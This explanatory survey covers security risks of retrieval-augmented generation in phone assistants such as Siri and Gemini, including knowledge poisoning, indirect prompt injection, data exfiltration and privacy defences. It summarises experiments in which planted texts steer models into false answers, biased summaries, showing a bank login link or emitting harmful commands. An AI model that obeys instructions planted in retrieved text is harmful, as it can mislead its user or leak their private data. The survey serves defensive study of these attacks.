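# Security risks of retrieval-augmented generation on phones: how outside text can make an assistant leak data or mislead its user

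## How a phone assistant finds text before it answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name researchers introduced in 2020, is a design in which a system first searches for relevant text and then gives it to a language model to answer from. A language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. RAG lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as this morning's news, a company's files or one person's email. Phone makers use RAG to answer questions about their customers' own lives. Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini can now search a user's mail and photos, and the web, before they reply.

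Other people write much of the text a phone assistant searches. Most of what is in an inbox came from someone else, and anyone can publish a web page. A person who gets a passage in front of the model therefore has some chance of changing the answer or making the assistant leak private data. That chance depends on how the search works. For example, a traveller might ask the phone, "When is my flight and what is the baggage rule?"

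### From question to answer

The answer is in a booking confirmation in the inbox and the airline's luggage conditions, which the traveller saved as a PDF. These two texts, and every other message, note and file that the retrieval step can search, make up the corpus.

Long before the user asks a question, software splits each text into chunks, which are passages of a few sentences or paragraphs. Google's *AI Edge RAG guide for Android* warns developers that chunk size involves a trade-off. A chunk that is too long covers too many subjects to match any one question well, and one that is too short lacks the context that explains it. If "23 kg" falls in one chunk and "only on flights within Europe" in the next, the model may receive the number without its condition. Overlap between neighbouring chunks reduces this problem. Navatech, whose work-safety app Google DeepMind describes, splits company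 documents into overlapping chunks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Google's sample app uses lists of 768 numbers and stores them in a small database on the phone. Embedding models can be small too. *Introducing EmbeddingGemma* (Choi and Dua, 2025) describes one with 308 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, designed for phones and similar devices. Converting the chunks takes time and battery power, but the phone can do it in advance, for instance while charging, as Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

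The sample app's default embedding model comes in a version that accepts at most 256 tokens. That version embeds only the first 256 tokens of a longer chunk, so the rest of the chunk doesn't affect its ranking.

When the traveller asks the question, the embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers as well, and the software compares that list with the list for each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity. It treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

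cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / ( √(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) )

Here q is the embedding of the question, d is the embedding of a chunk, and n is the number of entries in each. The top line, the dot product, grows when the two lists are large in the same places. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only direction counts. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

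A worked example needs only three numbers per text instead of 768. Let the question be (2, 1, 0), the booking confirmation (3, 1, 0), the baggage paragraph (1, 3, 0) and a friend's message about dinner (0, 1, 3). The confirmation scores (2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0) / (√5 × √10), which is 7 / 7.07, or 0.99. The baggage paragraph scores 0.71 and the dinner message 0.14. The software then passes on the top-k, the k texts with the highest scores. Google's sample app sets k to 2, so it would pass on the confirmation and the baggage paragraph but not the dinner message.

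Suppose a stranger sends an email about "changes to the baggage rule for your flight", and its embedding is (2, 2, 0). It scores 6 / 6.32, or 0.95, which puts it in second place and pushes the airline's real paragraph out of the top two. The formula doesn't take into account who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. The stranger's email is a planted document, which is any text, from a web page to a notification, that an attacker has written or altered so that an assistant will retrieve it.

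Real systems calculate the score in different ways. Killingback and colleagues give each text several embeddings, match each of the question's embeddings with the most similar one in the document, and average the results. This score also measures only similarity. Apple didn't give a scoring formula in its announcement of the new Siri, so the example shows the standard method, which may not be Apple's.

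Next the software assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, by combining the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text into a single sequence of tokens. Space in the context is limited, especially on a phone, where a long context uses up scarce memory, so the software may have to shorten or drop passages. In their survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) regard this assembly of the context as a critical weak point that researchers have examined too little. The order of the passages, where the software cuts them and which evidence they push out can each affect the answer.

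Last, the model generates its reply token by token. On a phone, this step takes most of the time, while searching a local corpus typically takes under 10 milliseconds, according to *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The traveller reads a sentence or two giving a departure time and a weight limit. Unless the app displays its sources, the traveller sees neither the passages behind the answer nor the ones they displaced.

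### Lookups that use no embeddings

Many lookups on a phone don't use embeddings. An assistant may send a few words to a web search engine, ask the calendar for everything on Friday, or search the mailbox for the airline's name. These count as retrieval here because software selects text that the user did not write and places it in the context. RAG researchers also count search without embeddings as retrieval. Killingback and colleagues, for example, compare their system with RAG built on embeddings and with RAG built on BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

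An assistant can also use text without ranking it first. Siri can answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and according to Levytam's *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (2026), the 17 November test version of Apple's phone software lets it use the full text of a web page open in Safari. A passage planted in that page can enter the context as soon as the user asks about the page, without having to outscore other text, but the attacker must first get the user to open the page.

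### Where the data sit and who can see them

A phone assistant can keep both its corpus and its model in the cloud, keep both on the phone, or divide the steps between the phone and the cloud.

In the cloud arrangement, the provider's servers hold the texts, the index and the language model, while the phone sends the question and displays the answer. Google's Gemini tends toward this arrangement. Google (2024) described the assistant on Android as doing complex personal tasks within Google's own ecosystem. In January 2026, the company began to link Gemini to paying US users' Gmail, Photos and YouTube history through a test feature called Personal Intelligence, according to beSpacific's *Google Gemini AI Can Now Really Know Everything About You* (2026), a repost of a technology-news item. Google's servers already held that material. In May, Brooks (2026) announced more features for Google's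 most advanced Android devices in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*. Many of them run on the same infrastructure as the company's other products, according to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*.

The provider of a cloud system can read the traveller's question and the passages retrieved for it, even if its policies forbid this. Palanisamy and colleagues list this exposure as one of the main drawbacks of cloud RAG, especially for medical, financial and legal material. An intruder in the provider's systems might see the same data.

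In the on-device arrangement, everything stays on the phone, including the language model. This on-device model is usually much smaller than a cloud model. Google's sample app works this way by default, using a model with one billion parameters. Navatech's app searches hundreds of documents on a worker's phone. Apple uses on-device models for some narrower jobs, such as deciding which notifications deserve priority, an example from its September 2026 privacy notice.

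If the app sends nothing out, nobody outside the phone sees the question, the passages or the answer. But changing one line of code in Google's sample app can replace the local embedding model with one in Google's cloud. The app then sends the text of each chunk to Google for conversion, even though the finished database stays on the phone. Google's *AI Edge RAG guide* also offers developers a choice between a local language model and a server-based one.

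Keeping the data on the phone protects the traveller from a provider that might look through it, but not from the stranger's email, which the phone received from outside and then indexed.

Apple's current Siri is a hybrid. Apple (2026) announced it in June as Siri AI. It launched publicly in mid-September, a few days before Christoffel (2026) reported on the first update in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*. Ahmed (2026) confirmed in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* that the released version can use messages, emails and other personal information. Washenko (2026) reported in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* that an update on 26 October added more Siri tools. The November test version also gives Siri access to Health data. The assistant needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. Apple said in June that it would at first withhold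 Siri AI from iPhones in the European Union, and from China altogether until it had met regulatory requirements there.

The phone searches for personal material locally, but the answer may be generated elsewhere. A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator queries the index behind Spotlight, the phone's built-in search, and Apple states that this index works entirely on the device. In its June description of the models, Apple lists two that run on the phone, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Larger models run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests that exceed the phone's power. The most capable of these models, which handles complex reasoning and tool use, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

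So the traveller's question can leave the phone by two routes with different privacy rules. If Siri finds the confirmation in the local index but needs a large model to write the answer, the phone sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, along with the personal data the model needs. Apple promises that these servers keep nothing afterwards and that its staff cannot see the content, though it may record the request's size, the features involved and the time taken. If the baggage rule has to come from the web, Apple states in *Search & Privacy*, updated in October 2026, that it may receive and store all or part of the request. It does not link the stored text to the user's account, but it may use it to improve search.

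Apple lets users check these promises in part by exporting a log of the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also commits to publishing the software that runs on Google's servers so that it can be inspected, and to making its devices reject any version it has not approved. It added that the Google-hosted part would reach its full protections only gradually over the summer. In June, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* concluded that this part's security rested largely on Apple's word until Apple opened it to outside inspection.

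Google also has a hybrid system, Magic Cue, which offers suggestions inside apps on Pixel phones, for instance when the user opens a conversation in Google Messages. 9to5Google reports that it combines a small Gemini model on the phone with larger ones in the cloud. The cloud part runs in a sealed environment, and Google promises in *Private AI Compute* that nobody but the user, not even Google, can read the data there.

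All of these protections control who can see the data, but a sealed server still processes a planted document the same way as a genuine one.

### How outsiders' text gets in

An attacker needs a place to write that the assistant will later search. Phones offer at least six:

- Web pages. Anyone can publish one, and it can reach every user who asks a matching question. Siri AI draws on the web for up-to-date answers on almost any topic.
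- Email. The sender needs only an address. One of Apple's own examples for Siri is finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email.
- Calendar invitations. The person who sends the invitation writes its title, place and notes. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features to which Siri belongs, uses upcoming calendar events.
- Notifications. These carry text from messages and apps to the screen, often within seconds of someone writing it. Even before Siri AI, in Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company named notifications among the material that Siri's suggestions drew on.
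- Shared files. A colleague's document, or a PDF from a group chat, may contain passages by people whom the user has never met.
- App records. These are the entries that an app keeps about its user, such as a bank's list of payments, where the payer may have written the reference line. Siri can search apps whose developers have connected them to Spotlight; MacRumors describes the index as open to any app that does so.

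An attacker can email a chosen person, and the message can stay in the mailbox for months until the user asks a question that matches it. A web page can reach people the attacker doesn't know, but it must compete with every other page on the subject. A payment reference has room for only a few words, but it appears in a list that the user has good reason to trust.

A phone assistant can combine text from the web with the user's private data in a single task. Scientific American describes a demonstration at Apple's June presentation in which Siri helped plan a party by taking a football schedule from the internet, finding a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages and drafting an invitation to a group chat. In a task like this, the assistant can draw on both a stranger's web page and the user's private messages while also having a way to send text to other people.

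### False facts and planted instructions

A planted document can work in two ways. In one, called knowledge poisoning, it contains false content that the model takes as evidence. For example, a travel site might list an airline's free baggage allowance as two 30 kg bags when it is really one 23 kg bag. The assistant retrieves the page, the model repeats the figure, and the traveller packs too much. The model has worked as designed, because it answered from the text it received.

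Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in outside text so that the model follows them as if the user or developer had given them. For example, an airline newsletter might contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to reply in rhyme. A traveller who asks about the flight then gets the correct time and baggage allowance, but in a couplet. The injection is called "indirect" because the instruction arrives in text the assistant fetches, and nobody types it into the assistant.

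The injection can work because, as Scientific American explains, text from an email or a web page can reach the model in the same stream as the user's instructions and may then function as a command. A secretary who opens a letter reading "send me the office keys" knows that it is not from the boss, but the model has to infer from the wording and position of the text which parts carry authority, and it can get this wrong. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google announced new safeguards against prompt injection for tasks that Gemini carries out on the phone.

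A model that never obeyed injected instructions would ignore the request to rhyme but could still repeat the false 30 kg baggage allowance. A model that checked every fact perfectly would reject the false allowance but could still rhyme, because the request makes no factual claim. A defence against one kind of attack may therefore not stop the other, and a single document can attempt both. Either can produce a wrong answer, but leaks depend more on injection, because the model usually has to do something with private data beyond answering the question.

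The typical attacker can write one item, such as an email, a page or an invitation. The attacker chooses the wording and can guess likely questions, since many people with a booking will ask about baggage. But the attacker cannot read the question, the rest of the corpus or the reply, and cannot alter the model, the developer's instructions or the phone. Palanisamy and colleagues also cover stronger attackers, who tamper with the index on the device or corrupt the model itself, but someone with that much access has little need to plant a document. Some experiments give the attacker extra help, such as a copy of the embedding model. Their success rates apply to a stranger sending one email only if the attack still works without that help.

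These limits hinder theft more than deception. To mislead the traveller, the attacker needs the assistant to retrieve the planted text and the model to use it, and the assistant then gives the traveller the result. Stealing the booking number also requires exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. An attacker who never sees the reply needs another way to get the data out, such as a message the assistant sends, a web address it loads or a link the user taps.

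## Formal analysis of steering and leakage

A planted document changes an answer only if the retrieval step places it in the top-k and the model then produces the output the attacker wants. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The attacker's chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(steered given retrieved)

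Suppose the stranger's email reaches the top-k for 60% of travellers' baggage questions, and the model repeats its false allowance in half of those cases. The attack then works for 30% of the questions. The formula follows from the rule for conditional probability and the fact that a document can't steer a model that never reads it. A model may also give the false answer by mistake, so a fair test compares results with and without the planted document.

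Some attacks have more steps. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of assistants that save notes about their users, multiplies three rates: how often the assistant saves the attacker's note, how often it retrieves a saved note, and how often it uses a retrieved one. An attack by email also has an extra step, because a spam filter may keep the message out of the corpus.

The wording of a planted document affects both factors and can raise one while lowering the other. An email that only repeated the traveller's question would match it almost perfectly but would contain no false answer. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in product search, where an attacker adds text to a product's description so that the model will recommend it. Earlier tests had put the altered description straight into the context, so they measured only P(steered given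 retrieved). When the descriptions had to compete for a place in the context, about a fifth were not retrieved. Those containing stock phrases that told the model to abandon its task did worst, and only 59% of them were retrieved, because the added words weakened the match with the query.

### Why a small k cuts both ways

Suppose the traveller asks how many bags the fare includes, and the retrieval step gives these invented scores to three honest documents and one planted one:

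| Document | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Airline's luggage conditions | 0.90 |
| Booking confirmation | 0.84 |
| Stranger's email (planted) | 0.80 |
| Friend's message about packing | 0.76 |

With k = 3, the context contains the luggage conditions, the confirmation and the stranger's email, but no longer the friend's message. Counting each document equally, the planted share of the context is one third. With k = 10, the context also includes the friend's message and six lower-scoring texts from the rest of the corpus, and the planted share falls to one tenth.

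To enter the top-k, a single planted document must outscore the honest document ranked k-th. At k = 3, that is the friend's message, which scores 0.76. At k = 10, it is the tenth-best honest text, which might score only 0.55. A vaguer email scoring 0.70 would then be left out of the context at k = 3 but included at k = 10. A small k makes it harder for a planted document to get in, but if one does, the context contains fewer honest texts that might contradict it.

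Raising k can increase or decrease the attacker's overall chance of success. If P(retrieved) rises from 0.4 at k = 3 to 0.8 at k = 10 while P(steered given retrieved) falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the attacker's chance drops from 0.20 to 0.16. If the second factor falls only to 0.3, the chance rises to 0.24. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested k = 2, 3 and 5 across 432 configurations. Raising k from 2 to 5 made a planted passage about nine percentage points more likely to be retrieved, but the effect on the final answer depended heavily on the retrieval method and the set of questions.

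An attacker who plants five well-matched emails could fill the whole context at k = 3 and half of it at k = 10. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in their experiments, and the attack's success rate began to fall only once k exceeded five.

The share of planted texts is also a poor measure of their influence. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives a theorem that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a filtered system, assuming the model answers correctly whenever most of the retrieved texts are unpoisoned. Yet Zou and colleagues found that one planted text among five was enough to produce the false answer for 35% to 54% of questions. The theorem also bases the chance that a retrieved text is poisoned on the share of poisoned texts in the whole corpus, after allowing for the filters. But an attacker who plants one email among 10,000 writes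 it to match the traveller's question, so it is far more likely than an average email to be among the three that the model reads.

With indirect prompt injection, the share may matter even less. Genuine luggage conditions contradict a false allowance, but they have no bearing on whether the assistant should obey an instruction to write in rhyme. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that a single optimised text, once retrieved, could consistently take over a system's behaviour.

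### A formal threat model

The two-factor formula describes steering. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, also define leakage, and set out what they believe to be the first formal threat model for RAG. They sort attackers by their access to the model and their knowledge of the data:

| Access | No prior knowledge of the data | Knows some of the training data or corpus |
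|---|---|---|
| Asks questions and reads answers | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| Inspects the system's internals | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

The stranger who emails the traveller fits none of these categories, because even the weakest, the Unaware Observer, can question the assistant and read its replies. The stranger can do neither, but can write text that the assistant will search, an ability the table doesn't include. Among studies of poisoning, *ShieldRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can read the corpus, while Zou and colleagues assume the attacker cannot.

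One of the three kinds of attack that Arzanipour and colleagues define is document-level membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document is in the corpus. That fact alone can be sensitive, for instance if the document is a letter from a cancer clinic. They define the attack as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the corpus. The attacker submits a question, receives the system's answer and the chosen document, and guesses whether it came from the corpus. The system protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can do more than negligibly better than 50%. As written, the game understates the danger, because the attacker learns which document is at stake only after asking the question, while a real attacker could ask about the clinic directly.

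Content leakage occurs when part of a sensitive document appears word for word in the answer. A looser version of the definition also counts text that is similar enough to pass a set threshold. The typical attacker asks a question that retrieves documents on some topic and adds a request to repeat them. This definition suits a hospital chatbot that strangers can question, but on a phone the person asking is normally the owner. The assistant is working as intended when it gives the owner their booking number, and the answer becomes a leak only when someone else can read it.

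In the third attack, poisoning, the attacker adds documents to the corpus. Under the definition, the attack succeeds if at least one of them is retrieved for the target question, so the definition covers only the retrieval condition. In the worked example, the stranger's email would count as a successful attack at k = 10 even if the model ignored it and gave the airline's correct allowance.

### What differential privacy would guarantee

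Against membership inference, Arzanipour and colleagues propose differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect the output. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ in a single document, M the randomised system that answers from them, and S any set of possible outputs. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such choice,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

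A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows a small probability of failure. With δ at zero, one document can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. In the coin game, any attacker would guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, and 99.995% at ε = 10, so ε = 10 guarantees almost no protection.

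Arzanipour and colleagues' final bound on the attacker's advantage contains only δ, but it should also contain ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, their formula gives zero, yet the attacker's chance of answering "yes, it's in the corpus" can differ by as much as 0.46 depending on whether the document is in the corpus.

A more basic problem with their method is that noise in the ranking can't hide a document whose full text then goes to the model. They add random noise to each document's similarity score before choosing the top-k, and argue that the model can't undo this protection later. But a corpus without the clinic's letter can never return the letter, however noisy the scores. If the full corpus returns it 90% of the time, the inequality holds only when δ is at least 0.9.

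Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, apply differential privacy to the answer instead. Their system randomly splits the retrieved documents into separate groups, has a copy of the model read each group, and chooses each token by a noisy vote among the copies, so one document can change only one vote per token. An improved version reduces privacy loss by using the noisy vote only where the copies disagree with a model that has read no documents. For a single question, it gave better answers than a model without retrieval at a privacy budget ε of about 10.

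Privacy loss adds up over repeated use, so ten answers at ε = 1 each can reach a total ε of 10. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that applying the voting method afresh to every question could require a total ε as large as 1,000 for useful answers. Giving each document its own privacy budget kept the total near 10 over hundreds of questions. At that level the system still withstood a strong membership attack, so practical protection can be better than the worst-case figure. However, the system stops retrieving a document once its budget is used up, so a traveller who checked the same booking every day would eventually lose access to it through the assistant.

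*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee rules out copying private text from the retrieved documents, because the output must stay similar when a document changes. That works when the answer appears in many patients' records, but the traveller's departure time appears in only one email. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, if a model without that email would guess the right time once in a thousand tries, a model with it can give the right time at most about 2.7 times in a thousand. The same inequality would limit the influence of the stranger's planted email, but a setting strict enough to make that email harmless would also make the booking confirmation useless.

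### The lethal trifecta

Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal to the person who reads it. The stranger can't read the answer, so they need another way to get the data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), by the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three abilities that together make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Loading an image from a web address can be enough for the third, because the address can contain stolen text.

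The trifecta is most useful as a claim that this kind of theft requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them blocks it. An assistant that can't reach the traveller's mail can't leak the booking number. If it never reads text from strangers, it never receives a planted instruction, and if it can't send anything out, the number stays on the phone. Willison reports that companies usually fixed such flaws by closing the outgoing channel, which left the model just as likely to follow planted instructions.

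Willison also makes the stronger claim that an attacker can "easily" trick any assistant with all three abilities, but this doesn't follow from the three conditions alone. They show where theft is possible. Its likelihood depends on the two probabilities in the formula, that the planted text reaches the context and that the model follows it, which it may do on one occasion and not on the next.

Phone assistants tend to meet all three conditions because their most useful tasks need them. Willison (2025) guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that security concerns caused the delay, since the planned Siri would combine private data, messages from strangers and the power to act in apps. Scientific American applied the trifecta to the version Apple announced in June 2026 and concluded that it had all three.

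Theft requires private data and an outgoing channel as well as untrusted content, but deception needs only untrusted content and a user who believes the reply. A planted page could make an assistant give the wrong baggage allowance even if the assistant could read only public web pages and send nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers based partly on the trifecta, allows an unsupervised assistant no more than two of three properties. It widens the trifecta's third property, communicating externally, to include changing anything, so it also covers harm such as deleting files. Meta states that following the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in the reply, which it classes as a less serious outcome.

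Deception can also leak data when the developer has blocked the assistant from sending it. An assistant that can't send messages might still repeat a false customer-service number from a planted page. If the traveller calls that number and reads out the booking reference, the attacker gets it directly from the traveller.

### Whether on-device processing removes the risk

Some users may conclude that an assistant running on the phone itself is safe from these risks. They would reason that the data never leave the phone, so nobody else can obtain them, and outside text can therefore do no harm.

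The system's design determines whether data stay on the phone. Palanisamy and colleagues describe three forms of on-device RAG: local retrieval with a local model, local retrieval with a cloud model, and local retrieval with answers built from fixed templates. Only the second, which Siri uses when a request needs a large model, sends the question and personal data off the phone. In the other two, the provider need not see any of this information.

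The stranger who sent the email may still obtain the data even if the provider sees nothing. If the local model can read the mailbox and the assistant can send messages or load web addresses, all three parts of the trifecta are present on the phone. Cutting off every outgoing channel would block the theft, but an assistant that runs entirely on the phone can still have such channels.

Local processing doesn't stop outside text from steering the model either. A local model still reads the stranger's email in the same context as the traveller's question. Google has acknowledged, in a passage that Willison quotes, that current language models don't rigorously separate instructions from untrusted outside text. This comes from how the models work, so moving one from a data centre to a phone doesn't change it. Fixed templates help against injection, since a template with a blank for the baggage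 allowance can't produce a reply in rhyme, but the blank can still end up with the wrong number.

Running on the phone may even increase the risk of steering. Limited memory favours a small k, so a planted document that is retrieved takes up a larger share of the context. Palanisamy and colleagues also note that small models generally have weaker world knowledge and reasoning, which could make false claims harder for them to recognise, and that on-device systems have less capacity for monitoring. A cloud provider might notice the same planted text in thousands of users' requests, but a provider can't see the attack if everything happens on the phone.

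## Laboratory experiments on false answers from planted documents

An attack's success depends on how likely the planted text is to be retrieved and then to steer the model's answer. Formal analysis can't provide these probabilities, so researchers estimate them by adding planted texts to a public corpus, asking questions, and counting how often the model gives an answer they chose in advance. Much of the later work builds on PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

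### Five planted texts per question

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million passages from web pages). From each set they took 100 questions with short factual answers, such as who wrote the theme music for *Mission: Impossible*. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question (John Williams for the *Mission: Impossible* one), and the researchers checked that it differed from the right answer.

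The researchers planted five texts for every question, and the retrieval step passed the five highest-ranked texts to the model. The attacker could not read the corpus or query the model. The attacker had a copy of the embedding model in one version of the experiment and knew nothing about it in the other.

Each planted text opens with an exact copy of the target question to meet the retrieval condition, because no other text would be more similar to the question. To meet the generation condition, it continues with a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presents the wrong answer as fact. The researchers tested each passage by giving it to a model as the only context. If the model didn't produce the wrong answer, GPT-4 wrote another passage, and on average it needed fewer than three attempts. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can replace the opening question with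 words chosen by a search procedure to raise the similarity score.

When the attacker knew nothing about the embedding model, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions, depending on the question set and the language model. The eight language models included GPT-4 and open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. Before the attack, the default system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. Having a copy of the embedding model gave the attacker little advantage, with success ranging from 74% to 99%.

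The researchers also planted each part on its own and tried a plain instruction to give the wrong answer. Each cell below gives the share of planted texts that reached the context, followed by the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| False passage only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
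| Question and false passage | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |
| Instruction that names the question | 73%, 62% | 99%, 93% | 75%, 71% |

The top row is a control. A context filled with copies of the question and no false claim produced the chosen wrong answer at most 6% of the time, so the false passage accounts for nearly all of the effect. On HotpotQA, the false passage reached the context even without the question in front of it. On the other two datasets, it filled less than half of its places in the context unless the question came before it.

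The table also shows that the main test greatly favoured the attacker. There were five planted texts and the context had room for five, so a retrieval rate of 96% means that nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. The 97% success rate therefore mostly measures how a model answers when nearly all of its context repeats the same false claim.

The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any reply that contained the wrong answer. In one case GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber, and the software still counted the reply as a success. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

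On 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted texts reached the context in 0.3% of cases and changed none of the answers, so the attack could go unnoticed by anyone who never asks a target question. In another test, with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack's success rate stayed between 94% and 100%, because irrelevant passages don't displace the planted texts from the top five results.

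### One text per question, or one for several

An attacker may not manage to plant five texts. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five texts in the context came from the attacker, and success fell as honest ones took their places:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 35–54% | 56–76% | 75–91% | 87–93% | 93–100% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that five texts take a lot of effort to plant and are easier to detect. They also found that, for most of 50 Natural Questions queries, fewer than three of the top five passages retrieved by a normal system supported the correct answer, so five planted texts outnumber the supporting passages.

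This attack uses only one planted text per question. The text still opens with the question, but then describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer data. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that the false claim also carries over to related questions. On the same three question sets, with k = 5 and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the two versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. The original PoisonedRAG texts, limited to one per question, succeeded on 48% to 83%.

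Adding correct passages did much less to stop the new version, evidently because the planted text gives the model a reason to disregard them. The attack's success rate hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues raised k from 5 to 30. When they added more correct passages to the context, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14% for the single PoisonedRAG text, but only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81% for the new texts. This matters for the traveller because airlines do announce changes to their baggage rules by email, so a false notice would look like ordinary mail.

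However, this method requires the attacker to know the correct answer in order to dismiss it. Anyone can look up an airline's baggage allowance, but a stranger normally can't look up the departure time in somebody else's booking.

An attacker can also save effort by making each text serve several questions. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, sorted 500 questions into 100 groups of about five similar ones and planted one text per group. A search procedure adjusted each text's wording until its embedding was close, on average, to those of all the questions in its group. This requires a copy of the embedding model but not access to the corpus. Keeping the groups similar in size was important because a text that had to match more than 20 questions matched many of them badly.

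On average across four corpora of 3.7 million to 47.8 million passages, at least one planted text reached the model's context for 93% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 81%. The abstract's figure of over 90% holds only for HotpotQA. Also using 100 planted texts, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded on 69% to 81% of the HotpotQA questions but only 16% to 20% of those for the other three corpora, because it aims each text at a single question.

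The planted texts in this experiment carry instructions, so it tests indirect prompt injection more than knowledge poisoning. Instructions suit the goal because the same instruction to show a certain link can be used for every question, while each question needs its own false answer. On HotpotQA with k = 5, the default model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, displayed a bank login link in 81% of cases and produced harmful computer commands in 46% to 57%. The same kind of instruction never reached the context when it had no wording to match the questions.

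The attacks' success rate also depended on the embedding model. On HotpotQA with k = 5, 91% of attacks worked with the model that Geng and colleagues used by default, compared with 60% to 62% with two models from an older family, even though the attacker had a copy of the model in each case. Raising k didn't help the defender here. It retrieved more of the planted texts, which reinforced one another because they all carried the same instruction.

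### Slanted opinions and refusals

Many questions have no single right answer for an attacker to replace. Someone who asks whether to become a vegetarian wants a summary of the arguments, and an attacker can try to bias that summary. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with passages arguing both sides of more than 80 disputed topics from the website ProCon.org. A language model wrote up to 40 questions about each topic, as a curious user might.

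Their attacker edits existing documents, adding points that many of the questions touch on while keeping the author's stance. The edits can change at most about a fifth of the text. The attacker then uses a public ranking model to choose a short string of words that raises the document's ranking, and adds it to the text. To make the test harder, the researchers edited the five documents least relevant to each topic. The system passed three documents to one of two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

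A larger model then scored each reply as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), and the researchers measured how far the score moved. It moved by 0.48 to 0.50 on average with the attack. But it also moved by about 0.24 without the attack, because the models don't answer the same way every time, so roughly half of the movement was noise. The measure also ignores direction, so it can't by itself show that the replies moved the way the attacker wanted. The retrieval step provides better evidence. With the most vulnerable embedding model, the share of the top three documents that took the attacker's preferred stance rose by 22 to 26 percentage points.

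Gong and colleagues also let 54 students use the system, half with the edited documents and half without. On a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour), support for vegetarianism, which the attack aimed to raise, averaged 0.61 with the edited documents and 0.45 without them. Support for colonising space, which the attack aimed to lower, averaged 0.59 with the edited documents and 0.76 without them. Some of the difference may come from views the students already held, because each group had only 27 people and they gave their ratings after using the system.

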